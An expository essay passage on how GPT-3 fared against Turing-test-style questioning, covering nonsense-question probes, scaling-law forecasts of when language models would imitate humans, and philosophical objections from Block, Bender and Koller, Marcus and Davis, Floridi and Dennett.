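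GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes, that dogs were its favourite animal because they are loyal, and that animals don't have three legs because they would fall over. It also answered obscure questions, such as whom José Raúl Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have taken GPT-3 for a human.

Questions that people rarely ask were more revealing. GPT-3 got four out of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker suspected that the model had less to draw on because few web pages compare such things. When he asked nonsense questions, GPT-3 answered as if they made sense. It answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked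 whether it understood the questions, GPT-3 replied that it did.

GPT-3 treated questions with false premises in the same way. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600, a wrong answer that Lacker found fascinating because she was at least a political figure connected with the territory. It also gave 9,099 as the number before 10,000. A person in a hurry could make that last mistake, but hardly anyone would seriously answer, as GPT-3 did, that a blade of grass has an eye.

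Lacker concluded that a judge in a Turing test should ask some nonsense questions and avoid obscure trivia, where GPT-3 was already above human level. The advice to avoid trivia is debatable, since knowledge too broad for one person can also reveal a machine.

Lacker's exchange was interactive, which makes it closer to Turing's game than the experiments with news articles. But it was not a trial of that game, because Lacker knew he was talking to a machine, had no human witness to compare it with, and used a prompt that did not tell GPT-3 to pass for a person. He did find a weakness that an interrogator could exploit, at least with that prompt.

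### The prompting reply

Lacker warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically. His prompt gave no example of a nonsense question or of a refusal, and a text predictor given five confident answers will probably produce a sixth. He linked to Nick Cammarata's demonstration of a prompt that could handle nonsense, and *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* developed this approach in response to Lacker's examples. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) observes more generally that rewriting a prompt can significantly change how well a model does a task.

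The argument resumed in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published his own examples of GPT-3 answering nonsense questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* showed that GPT-3 could often reject such questions when the prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events properly. One participant in the discussion argued that GPT-3 simulates different kinds of speaker, and that the prompt has to specify a truthful one. Another doubted that the training data explained the original failure, since people often write "I don't know" online.

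This reply refutes the claim that GPT-3 could not respond differently to nonsense, because a failure with one prompt shows only what the model does with that prompt. The reply is also fair by the Turing test's standards, since a machine's makers can write its prompt before the game begins.

It is less clear what GPT-3 was detecting. Davis (2022) suspected that it was separating common questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense, in which case it would also reject strange but meaningful questions. Testing this requires odd but sensible questions, because a list of ordinary facts and obvious nonsense cannot distinguish the two explanations. Trials with such questions gave Davis's suspicion some support. With prompts of this kind, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar, a meaningful question whose answer nobody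 knows. It also predicted that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055.

The prompt was partly at fault because it offered no suitable reply to a sensible question with an unknown answer. One user added "don't know" as a third option. GPT-3 then gave that reply when asked for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, and still answered "yo be real" to a nonsense question about a poppycock revealing its inner confabulation. The user tested a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about the model Lacker had questioned two years earlier.

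To pass a Turing test, GPT-3 would have to do more than recognise nonsense. A human witness who hears about sporgling a morgle might laugh, ask what a morgle is or invent an answer on purpose, and would be unlikely to say "yo be real" every time. The prompt writers also knew they were preparing for nonsense questions. An interrogator who saw that nonsense no longer worked could ask about counting or objects in a box, where Lacker had found other mistakes. Lacker noted that prompts could fix some of these mistakes too. The prompt writers would still have to anticipate the questions or find a prompt that worked for unexpected ones.

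Later tests suggest that live questioning was a serious difficulty. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, passed for human in 20% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 66% for real people. Live questioning may not explain all of the contrast with the earlier experiments, in which people reading news articles did little better than chance, because the model and prompts were also different.

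## Forecasts that extrapolate GPT-3's prediction error

Readers were already close to guessing when they judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written a news article, so their judgments were a poor basis for forecasting. A language model's prediction loss, its average error in predicting the next token, could still fall. It had fallen along a smooth curve as models grew, and several people extended the curve to estimate when a model would write like a human.

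### From prediction loss to imitation

A model's loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given 10% has a loss of 2.30. The model's prediction loss is the average over a large amount of unfamiliar text. Some researchers measure it in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). Others report perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain.

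Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted one formula to models of images, video and mathematics:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the factor that limits the model, which can be its number of parameters, its training data or the computation used to train it. The constants x₀ and α come from fitting the curve to results. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes. The second term is the reducible loss, also called the excess loss, which shrinks towards zero as x grows.

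Some loss is irreducible because people are not fully predictable. Someone who writes "my favourite animal is" could continue in many ways, and even a perfect predictor can only give each continuation its true probability. Henighan and colleagues therefore interpreted L∞ as the entropy of the data, a measure of its unpredictability. They interpreted the reducible loss as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes. A model with no reducible loss would produce every possible text as often as people do, so a judge could only guess whether a person or the model had written a given text.

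The argument that scaling up a language model will let it pass the Turing test is that more computation predictably reduces the loss, and a model with no excess loss imitates people perfectly. In the formula, excess loss never reaches zero with finite computation, so a forecaster also has to decide how much excess loss a model can have and still pass.

For language, nobody knew where the floor was. The fitted law for GPT-3 and its smaller relatives was

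L(C) = (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^(−0.048) nats per token,

where C is computation in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The law has no L∞ term because, as Henighan and colleagues admitted, even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. It cannot hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict a loss close to zero, as if people never wrote anything surprising.

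The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen explained in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* why reducing a model's loss might lead to understanding. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. What it learns later reduces the loss much less. Learning that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes it, and not "he", reduces the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead reduces it even less. But once a model has learned the easy patterns, only difficult ones like these remain, so it has to learn them to improve further.

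Gwern had long found this argument logically sound but unconvincing. A model might need more text than exists, or it might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, because the loss had kept falling as forecast and new abilities had appeared as it fell.

### 2.2 million times GPT-3

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop-days, for which the law gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. In the 2020 discussion *Where is human level on text prediction?*, Gwern worked out what it would take to match people, on the assumption that human performance was about half that loss, or 0.86. The required increase in computation is

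(1.73 / 0.86)^(1 / 0.048) ≈ 2.2 million.

The exponent makes this figure very sensitive to the target loss. Halving the loss exactly, to 0.865, would take about 1.9 million times GPT-3's computation, and much of the difference between that and 2.2 million comes from rounding the target down to 0.86. Reaching 1 nat per token would take only about 95,000 times GPT-3's computation.

Gwern put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million, which makes the cost of the larger model roughly $10 trillion at 2020 prices. The OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated that better hardware and algorithms halve the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months. At that rate, the cost would fall 10,000-fold, from $10 trillion to $1 billion, after a little over 13 halvings. That would take nearly 18 years, until around 2038. Gwern also calculated an earlier date of about 2027, when the computation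 used in the largest AI projects would have grown 2.2 million-fold if it kept doubling every 3.4 months, though Gwern thought this a little unlikely.

The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about human performance, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts at about 0.7 bits per character. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or 0.62 bits per character at about four characters per token, which is already better than the supposed human level. One participant in the discussion did this conversion and concluded that GPT-3 was probably superhuman at prediction. By the same conversion, Gwern's target of 0.86 nats per token is 0.31 bits per character, about half the lowest estimate Claude Shannon gave for the entropy of English in 1951. The comparison is rough, because web pages may be more repetitive than the printed English Shannon used. But if Shannon's range is even approximately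 right for web text, no predictor could reach Gwern's target, however much computation it used.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also mixes units in a way that makes past progress look faster than it was. It reports that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, but the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss would be 2.3 in nats, so the improvement would be about a quarter.

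### Whether people are the right standard

Gwern believed that GPT-3 was still much worse than people at predicting text. A talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro seemed to support this, giving perplexities of 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans, but Gwern pointed out that the two figures came from different collections of text. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) later compared people and models on the same collection of web pages. People did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, so by this measure language models had passed human level before GPT-3.

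Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who started the 2020 discussion, worried that predicting internet text as well as a human might require human-level general intelligence. He reasoned that if GPT-3 already predicted better than people while still failing at common sense, that idea was more or less refuted, and he would expect AGI later. The 2022 result supports his conclusion. A model can apparently make up for poor reasoning with statistical habits and stored facts that people don't have. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises stored facts as a possible confounding factor in the experiment, and warns that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

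The result does not refute the claim that perfect prediction would bring perfect imitation, because people's skill at predicting text has little to do with their ability to pass as human. A human witness in a Turing test writes like a human effortlessly but may be very bad at guessing a stranger's next word. To imitate people, a model needs an excess loss near zero, which is much harder to reach than a person's score in a guessing game.

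### Trend lines in time

Matthew Barnett, who had opened the Metaculus question on the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, extrapolated the loss over time instead of over computation. In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), he gathered record results from Papers With Code, a website where users submit benchmark scores. He kept the benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later, fitted a straight line to each, and calculated when the line would reach Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character. One version of the method gave a median date of 18 June 2022 and a mean of 23 December 2024. Some benchmarks gave dates less than a year away, and one gave 2034.

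Barnett concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive in the next decade or two. Changing the target to anything between 0.4 and 0.8 bits moved the dates by only a few years. He listed several weaknesses, including that he had not estimated the entropy of each benchmark's text or considered alternatives to the straight lines he fitted.

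The straight lines are a serious problem because they conflict with the scaling law. Under that law, if computation doubles at regular intervals, the excess loss shrinks by the same fraction each time and never reaches zero. A straight line reaches zero on a definite date and then goes negative, which is impossible. Barnett defined "human-level" as zero excess loss, and noted that this would really be superhuman. Since the scaling law never reaches that point, his dates depend on the choice of a straight line.

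Barnett was updating an earlier forecast by Shen and colleagues. In 2017 they asked people to judge generated text, estimated that human-level text corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, and extrapolated to dates that Barnett gives as 2027 and 2037. Omohundro's figure for humans comes from their perplexity estimate.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden examined how language models' performance on practical tasks would improve as their loss fell. He plotted the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions against the logarithm of each model's loss. The benchmarks covered 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. In most categories, scores rose fairly steadily and at similar rates as loss fell. He extended these trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used a scaling law to estimate how much computation each level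 of loss would require.

Finnveden estimated that close-to-optimal scores would take at least a thousand times more computation than GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought a model would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to a million times more computation, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software might cut that to $10–100 billion, and five to ten years of better hardware to $1–10 billion. His best guess was that a model with such scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

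Finnveden's method depends on loss being a good guide to performance on other tasks, which later checks partly support. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that S-shaped curves predicted overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computation with an average error of 6 percentage points. The error grew with longer extrapolations, and Finnveden had to extrapolate across factors of a thousand to a million. None of his benchmarks measured whether a model could hold a conversation while someone tried to expose it as a machine, so his figures aren't estimates of what it would cost to pass a Turing test.

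Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, suggested a similar timescale without publishing a calculation. New Scientist's *Supersized AIs* (2021) quoted him as saying that scaling up existing methods, especially after "a decade or two of compute improvements", would probably make human-level language behaviour "easy to attain". This implies that it would be easy by roughly 2031 to 2041, so an expensive model could get there sooner.

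### How long an ideal judge would need

Using loss to forecast a Turing test pass requires linking it to a judge's verdict. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both at the research organisation Epoch, provided this link in what they called the Direct Approach. Their paper *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to produce any given text. The judge starts at even odds and reads one token at a time. A token that is twice as likely from a human as from the model doubles the odds in favour of a human, and one that is half as likely halves them.

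Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. After k tokens, the log-odds that the writer is human are the sum of k terms of the form

ln (probability of the token from a human / probability of the token from the model).

When a human really is writing, the average of these terms is the KL divergence per token, which is the excess loss. Call it ε. On average, the judge's log-odds move by ε nats with each token. A judge who stops on reaching odds of r to 1 therefore needs about

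T ≈ ln r / ε tokens.

For 99-to-1 odds, or 99% confidence, ln 99 is about 4.6 nats. At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 460 tokens, and at half that loss about 920. Individual trials vary a lot, because the odds wander up and down before they settle. (The judge also stops at the wrong verdict 1% of the time, and allowing for this lowers the first average to about 450.)

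Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, applied the same reasoning to the game and called T the time a model can survive. To connect it with computation, both works use a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Liu calculates that the excess loss is 1070 / C^0.154 nats per token if developers divide their computation optimally between N and D, where C is now measured in single operations. Raising C a hundredfold halves the excess loss and so doubles the survival time.

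Real judges don't know the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu accounted for this with a slowdown factor s, which divides every update by s and so multiplies the reading time by s. Liu estimated s at between 5 and 14 from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and correctly judged whether their partner was human 60–70% of the time. The median guess among Epoch's staff had been about 53.

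| Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs for 99-to-1 odds | With a slowdown of 10 | With a slowdown of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (Liu's estimate for GPT-4) | 33 | 330 | 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 4,600 | 24,000 |
| 0.005 | 920 | 9,200 | 49,000 |

Liu used a slowdown of 10 and a judge who stops at 10-to-1 odds, and calculated that the judge would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to identify GPT-4. This gave GPT-4 a good chance of passing a very short test. Liu had obtained the slowdown from people's success against chatbots that included GPT-4, so the calculation mostly extends a two-minute result to a slightly longer test. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's loss, so the figure of 0.14 depends on an estimate of its training computation and on the assumption that Hoffmann's law applied to it.

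Liu's second calculation was for a scientific paper of about 4,000 words, 27 times as long as a 150-word text. Scaling GPT to that length would take about two billion times GPT-4's computation and cost some 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated their estimate as only a soft upper limit. They assumed that a model nobody can tell from a skilled worker must be at least as competent as the worker, but they noted that a competent model need not seem human, since a program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use. Imitating people therefore takes more computation than doing their work. They called their figures highly speculative, and the middle 70% of their distribution for the required text length ran from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens.

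### Weak readers and active interrogators

The ideal judge is far better than any person at using statistical clues. Even someone who knew that a model uses "however" 3% too often would never notice it in a short chat. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges labelled speakers as human only 64% of the time when both were people, and 57% of the time when both were AIs. When a person talked with an AI, judges identified the AI only 56% of the time. A model can therefore have a large excess loss and still pass with judges like these.

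Liu's version of the game is a passive test, in which the judge only reads. If an ideal judge needs 460 tokens, a person reading the same text should need at least as many. This minimum may not hold for an interrogator, who can avoid ordinary subjects, because the excess loss is an average over ordinary writing.

Suppose a model has an average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, but half of it comes from the 1% of text that deals with very odd questions, where the excess loss is therefore 0.5 nats per token. An ideal judge reading ordinary text would still need 460 tokens, while one who asked only odd questions would need about nine. Kevin Lacker's nonsense questions exploited a weakness of this kind in GPT-3. The formula therefore gives no minimum for a live Turing test unless the model is equally good at everything an interrogator might ask.

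A second gap between loss and detection is that training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while a judge facing the machine reads text the model wrote. How quickly the judge gathers evidence then depends on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Liu treats the two divergences as roughly equal when the model is close to human, but they can differ considerably.

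At some point in a story, people might write "alive" almost every time and "dead" once in 10,000, while the model writes "dead" once in 20. This flaw adds only about 0.05 nats to the model's loss at that point, because the model still gives "alive" a probability of 95%. But when the model writes "dead", the judge sees a word that people almost never write there. The judge therefore gains an average of about 0.26 nats of evidence from the machine's text at each such point, five times the added loss. People also notice such contradictions best, so a person who misses thousands of slight statistical differences may still catch the machine at once when a dead character starts talking.

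In the three-party test, an ideal judge gets evidence from both witnesses and so needs only about half as much text from each as when judging one witness alone.

### Models trained to be assistants

The scaling argument is about a model trained only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people prefer, which changes what the model is imitating. People may prefer patient and thorough answers from an assistant, even if their own answers to the same question would be short and careless.

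*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting difference a "Turing-test gap". In the standard formula for preference training, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with how much people like that answer. If the original model matched how people answer, any preference between answers moves it away from them. Suppose people give a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, and training makes the long one four times as likely relative to the short one. The model then gives each half the time. An ideal judge reading human answers would gain about 0.19 nats of evidence from each one, and would reach 99-to-1 odds that a person wrote them after about 24 answers.

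Yuan and colleagues tested the effect on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using answers that people had written and voted on. They trained some models on all the answers equally and others with extra weight on the answers people liked or disliked. Extra weight in either direction made the models worse at predicting new human answers. Direct preference optimization, a widely used form of preference training, also moved models away from human answers after they had learned to match them. All the text came from people, so imitation of machine-written answers can't explain the result. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a leading chatbot.

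Developers can partly reverse this. Yuan and colleagues found that a persona prompt changed a model's average style but recovered less of the variety among people. Further training directly on human answers worked best.

Preference training weakens the forecasts, because a company can spend more on computation, reduce its base model's loss and still release a chatbot that sounds less human. It also makes the Turing test passes of the mid-2020s harder to attribute to excess loss approaching zero. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that human and AI writing still differed, especially in style and emotional tone. Models could by then pass as human in short conversations, but a careful statistical comparison could still distinguish them from people.

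### The forecast dates and the outcome

The forecasts had different targets, and none was simply the date of a pass in a five-minute game.

| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern (2020), in *Where is human level on text prediction?* | Half of GPT-3's loss | 2027 to 2038 |
| Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* | Close-to-optimal benchmark scores for $1–10 billion | 2025 to 2030 |
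| Barnett (2021), in *Forecasting progress in language models* | Loss of 0.6 bits per character | Median June 2022, mean December 2024 |
| Bowman (2021), quoted by New Scientist | Human-level language behaviour easy to attain | About 2031 to 2041 |
| Liu (2024) | Imitation for the length of a scientific paper, by scaling alone | 2133, with half of world output devoted to it |

GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party test in 2025. Barnett's mean date was the closest forecast of when people would start mistaking models for humans, and it was only months too early. But he had calculated the date for a model with no excess loss, and the differences that remained in AI writing suggest that nobody had built one.

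Gwern's and Bowman's ranges were too late if read as forecasts of this test. At one halving every 16 months, Gwern's $10 trillion model would still have cost about $750 billion in early 2025, far more than anyone had spent on training a model, so the pass did not depend on reaching the calculated loss. Either human-like conversation needed much less computation than Gwern assumed, or training and prompting helped the model pass, and probably both. However, Gwern was forecasting how well models would predict text, and never claimed that a machine would need human-level loss to get through five minutes of chat.

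In the two-hour interviews of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, a witness would write roughly 1,800 to 3,000 tokens at the pace of the two-minute online game. By the ideal-judge formula and Liu's assumptions, a model would need between 5 million and 130 million times GPT-4's computation to go undetected for that long, and nobody will have that much by 2029. To win, Kurzweil would therefore need judges who miss more than Liu assumed, or developers who train a model specifically to talk like a person.

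## The objection that GPT-3's fluency showed little intelligence

Forecasts of when a model will pass a Turing test matter most if a pass would reveal something about the model's intelligence. Many of GPT-3's critics doubted that it would. Some argued that a machine can talk fluently without understanding anything, and others that a short conversation samples too few abilities to measure intelligence. Good results on a wider range of tasks could answer the second objection. But if fluent talk never requires understanding, no amount of good conversation can prove that a machine understands.

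### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type. This standard is stricter than passing a single test, because it covers questions nobody asked and does not depend on how gullible the judge is. Block described a machine that would meet the standard but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

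The machine's programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on in this way until the hour is up. The argument is then:

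1. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones.
2. A machine that looked up its replies in the list would respond sensibly to anything the interrogator typed.
3. The machine would not be intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
4. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a machine produces its replies.

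Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of the method would stop crediting him with the moves.

The best reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each possible remark. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, that version still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table would need more entries than that by the interrogator's sixth sentence.

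Block answered that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair answer to anyone who defends the definition. But a real machine that copes with unrestricted questioning can't be looking up its replies, so it must use a more compact method. GPT-3 chooses from 50,257 tokens, and there are more possible strings of 18 tokens than atoms in the universe. It has far too few parameters to store a reply to every prompt, so it must have learned patterns that carry over to new ones.

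Those patterns could still be shallow. People get bored and misread questions during a long test, and Block suggested that a small table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most of them. (ELIZA later scored about as well as GPT-4o in one experiment.)

*Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The most obvious sign would be its ignorance of recent events, since its programmers wrote every reply beforehand, but Block had already pointed out that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either.

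### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Block's machine replies perfectly by definition. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a language model would eventually slip up. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Their argument runs as follows:

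1. What speakers intend to communicate concerns something outside language, such as a window that they want someone to open.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out how expressions relate to what speakers intend.
4. Therefore a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

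The octopus handles small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", whether or not passing would show intelligence. When they asked GPT-2 the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

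The third premise is the weak point. The octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas GPT-3 trained on a large part of the internet, where people have explained how to deal with bears and what sticks are good for. A model can use those explanations without having seen a stick. Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs for any program. But programmers often publish tests that state what their code should return, so a model trained on real code gets some of the information that the thought experiment leaves out. Ordinary prose also often reports what happened when somebody did something.

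Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus's failure to do so is no longer a good guide to what they can do. The general prediction, that such a system would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, is harder to refute because it sets no limit on how hard the test may be. A critic can also maintain the claim about meaning by counting good advice as only a skilful arrangement of words, but doing so gives up the prediction that an interrogator would notice a difference. The argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text, and many later models also learned from images and from people's ratings of their answers.

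### Marcus and Davis's everyday situations

Other critics tested GPT-3 on abilities that casual conversation seldom touches. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the best-known examples in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported six failures, including these:

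- A dining table is too wide for a doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half. Marcus and Davis noted that people would tip the table on its side or take off its legs, and that a table saw can't cut a door that is still standing.
- A lawyer due in court finds a stain on his suit trousers but has a clean, expensive bathing suit. GPT-3 sent him to court in the bathing suit, and a bailiff showed him in.
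- Someone with a bad cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, can't smell it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."
- Someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned correlations between words "and nothing more". In their view, GPT-3 ended the story with the drinker's death because words about death often follow phrases like "so you drink it", and not through any reasoning about whether the two juices were safe to mix.

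The examples show that GPT-3 could fail badly at everyday reasoning, but not how often it did. In their full list of experiments, Marcus and Davis said the sample was neither representative nor systematic. They had first tried the problems on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record of them.

Some of the failures may also have been reasonable ways to continue a story. A passage about an odd mixture, a blocked nose and a great thirst sounds like the start of a poisoning, and a novelist might also have the drinker die. The bathing suit could come from a comic sketch. The table saw is harder to excuse, since sawing off the top half of a door does not widen the doorway.

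Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 answered the juice question correctly when given a longer prompt with two possible answers and an explanation that some mixtures were dangerous and others were not. But they argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and in a Turing test the interrogator chooses the wording.

### Floridi and Chiriatti's three tests

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, semantics and ethics in 2020. They concluded that it was no more intelligent than an old typewriter, and that treating it as the beginning of general AI was "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply, agrees that GPT-3 would fail a Turing test as a chatbot but disputes what their three tests show.

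In the mathematics test, GPT-3 correctly solved x + 4 = 10 but then answered 50,000 for x + 40,000 = 100,000 (the correct answer is 60,000). Such a mistake could reveal a machine, because people can ignore the zeros and find the second problem almost as easy as the first. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue also gets a sum wrong, but in a way that a person might.

GPT-3's arithmetic is more mixed evidence about its intelligence. *Imitating Imitation* cites OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-3 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers and 80.2% accurate with three digits, but only about 25% accurate with four and 10% with five. It scored 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, and copying can't explain that score because only two of the 2,000 problems appeared with their answers in its training data. A version with 13 billion parameters scored only about 10% on three-digit problems, so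 the larger model had apparently learned something about arithmetic that the smaller one had not.

In their semantics test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 how many feet fit in a shoe. GPT-3 wrote a dialogue in which a man answers "Ten" and a boy asks how many inches are in a yard. They considered this irrelevant. But their prompt ended with a stray quotation mark, which made the question look like a line from a story, and GPT-3 continued the story. When the prompt was formatted for answering questions, GPT-3's most probable answer was "one".

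A correct answer would have proved little either. *Imitating Imitation* reports that the much weaker GPT-2 also answered "One" after seeing two examples with that answer, which asked how many cats fit in a car and how giraffes can perturb a lion. GPT-2 then gave the same answer to several other questions, including how many months are in a year.

For the ethics test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 what it thought about black people. It produced what reads like an interview with a racist man. The reply points out that a model writing such an interview is not necessarily giving its own opinion, though it accepts that language models can produce racist text and do harm. The result also has little bearing on intelligence, since intelligent people can be racist.

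Floridi and Chiriatti's main argument does not depend on these results. They observed that nobody can tell from a mown lawn whether a person or a robot mowed it, and that mowing well does not make a robot like a person in any other way. In their view, AI separates success at a task from the intelligence that people need for it. They therefore considered passing Turing's game necessary but not sufficient for a machine to count as intelligent.

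### Dennett and Chalmers on the other side

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in a 1985 chapter called "Can Machines Think?". In *Turing Tests*, a message to an AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) recommended the chapter and reported Dennett's view that people had misunderstood and misused the test. Experts later had to tell Dennett's own answers apart from GPT-3's imitations.

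Dennett argued that an unrestricted conversation is a severe test because the interrogator can raise any subject and combine subjects in ways nobody could prepare for. He thought a machine that could cope with this could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. One of his examples, adapted from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, was a sentence about a committee that denied a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Grammar allows "they" to mean either the committee or the group, so a reader has to know something about committees, parades and why officials refuse permits to tell which is meant. A single short question can therefore draw on a lot of knowledge.

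GPT-3's failures support Dennett's argument more than they damage it. Dennett was defending an interrogation in which the judge uses the freedom to ask anything. Such a judge could have typed any of Marcus and Davis's problems, and Kevin Lacker had already exposed GPT-3 with a few nonsense questions. The failures are good evidence that a different test, pleasant small talk, is weak.

Dennett's argument is limited because a conversation can't test some abilities. An interrogator can ask a witness how to run a shop for a year, but can't watch the witness do it. The argument assumes that a machine that gives a good answer could also run the shop, which is a separate empirical question. The two abilities usually go together in people, who have to learn about shops in much the same way whether they want to run one or talk about one. A language model may learn to talk about shops without acquiring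 the patience or judgment needed to run one.

In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett called the test a "conversation-stopper" that others had put to a practical use Turing had not intended. He still welcomed the contests, because they had produced unexpected observations about what machines could do.

David Chalmers thought GPT-3 showed "hints of general intelligence". In his contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, he gave more weight to its range of abilities than to its conversation, which he considered a highly polished version of what GPT-2 did. GPT-3 could play chess and Go, though not especially well, and could write computer programs from informal instructions.

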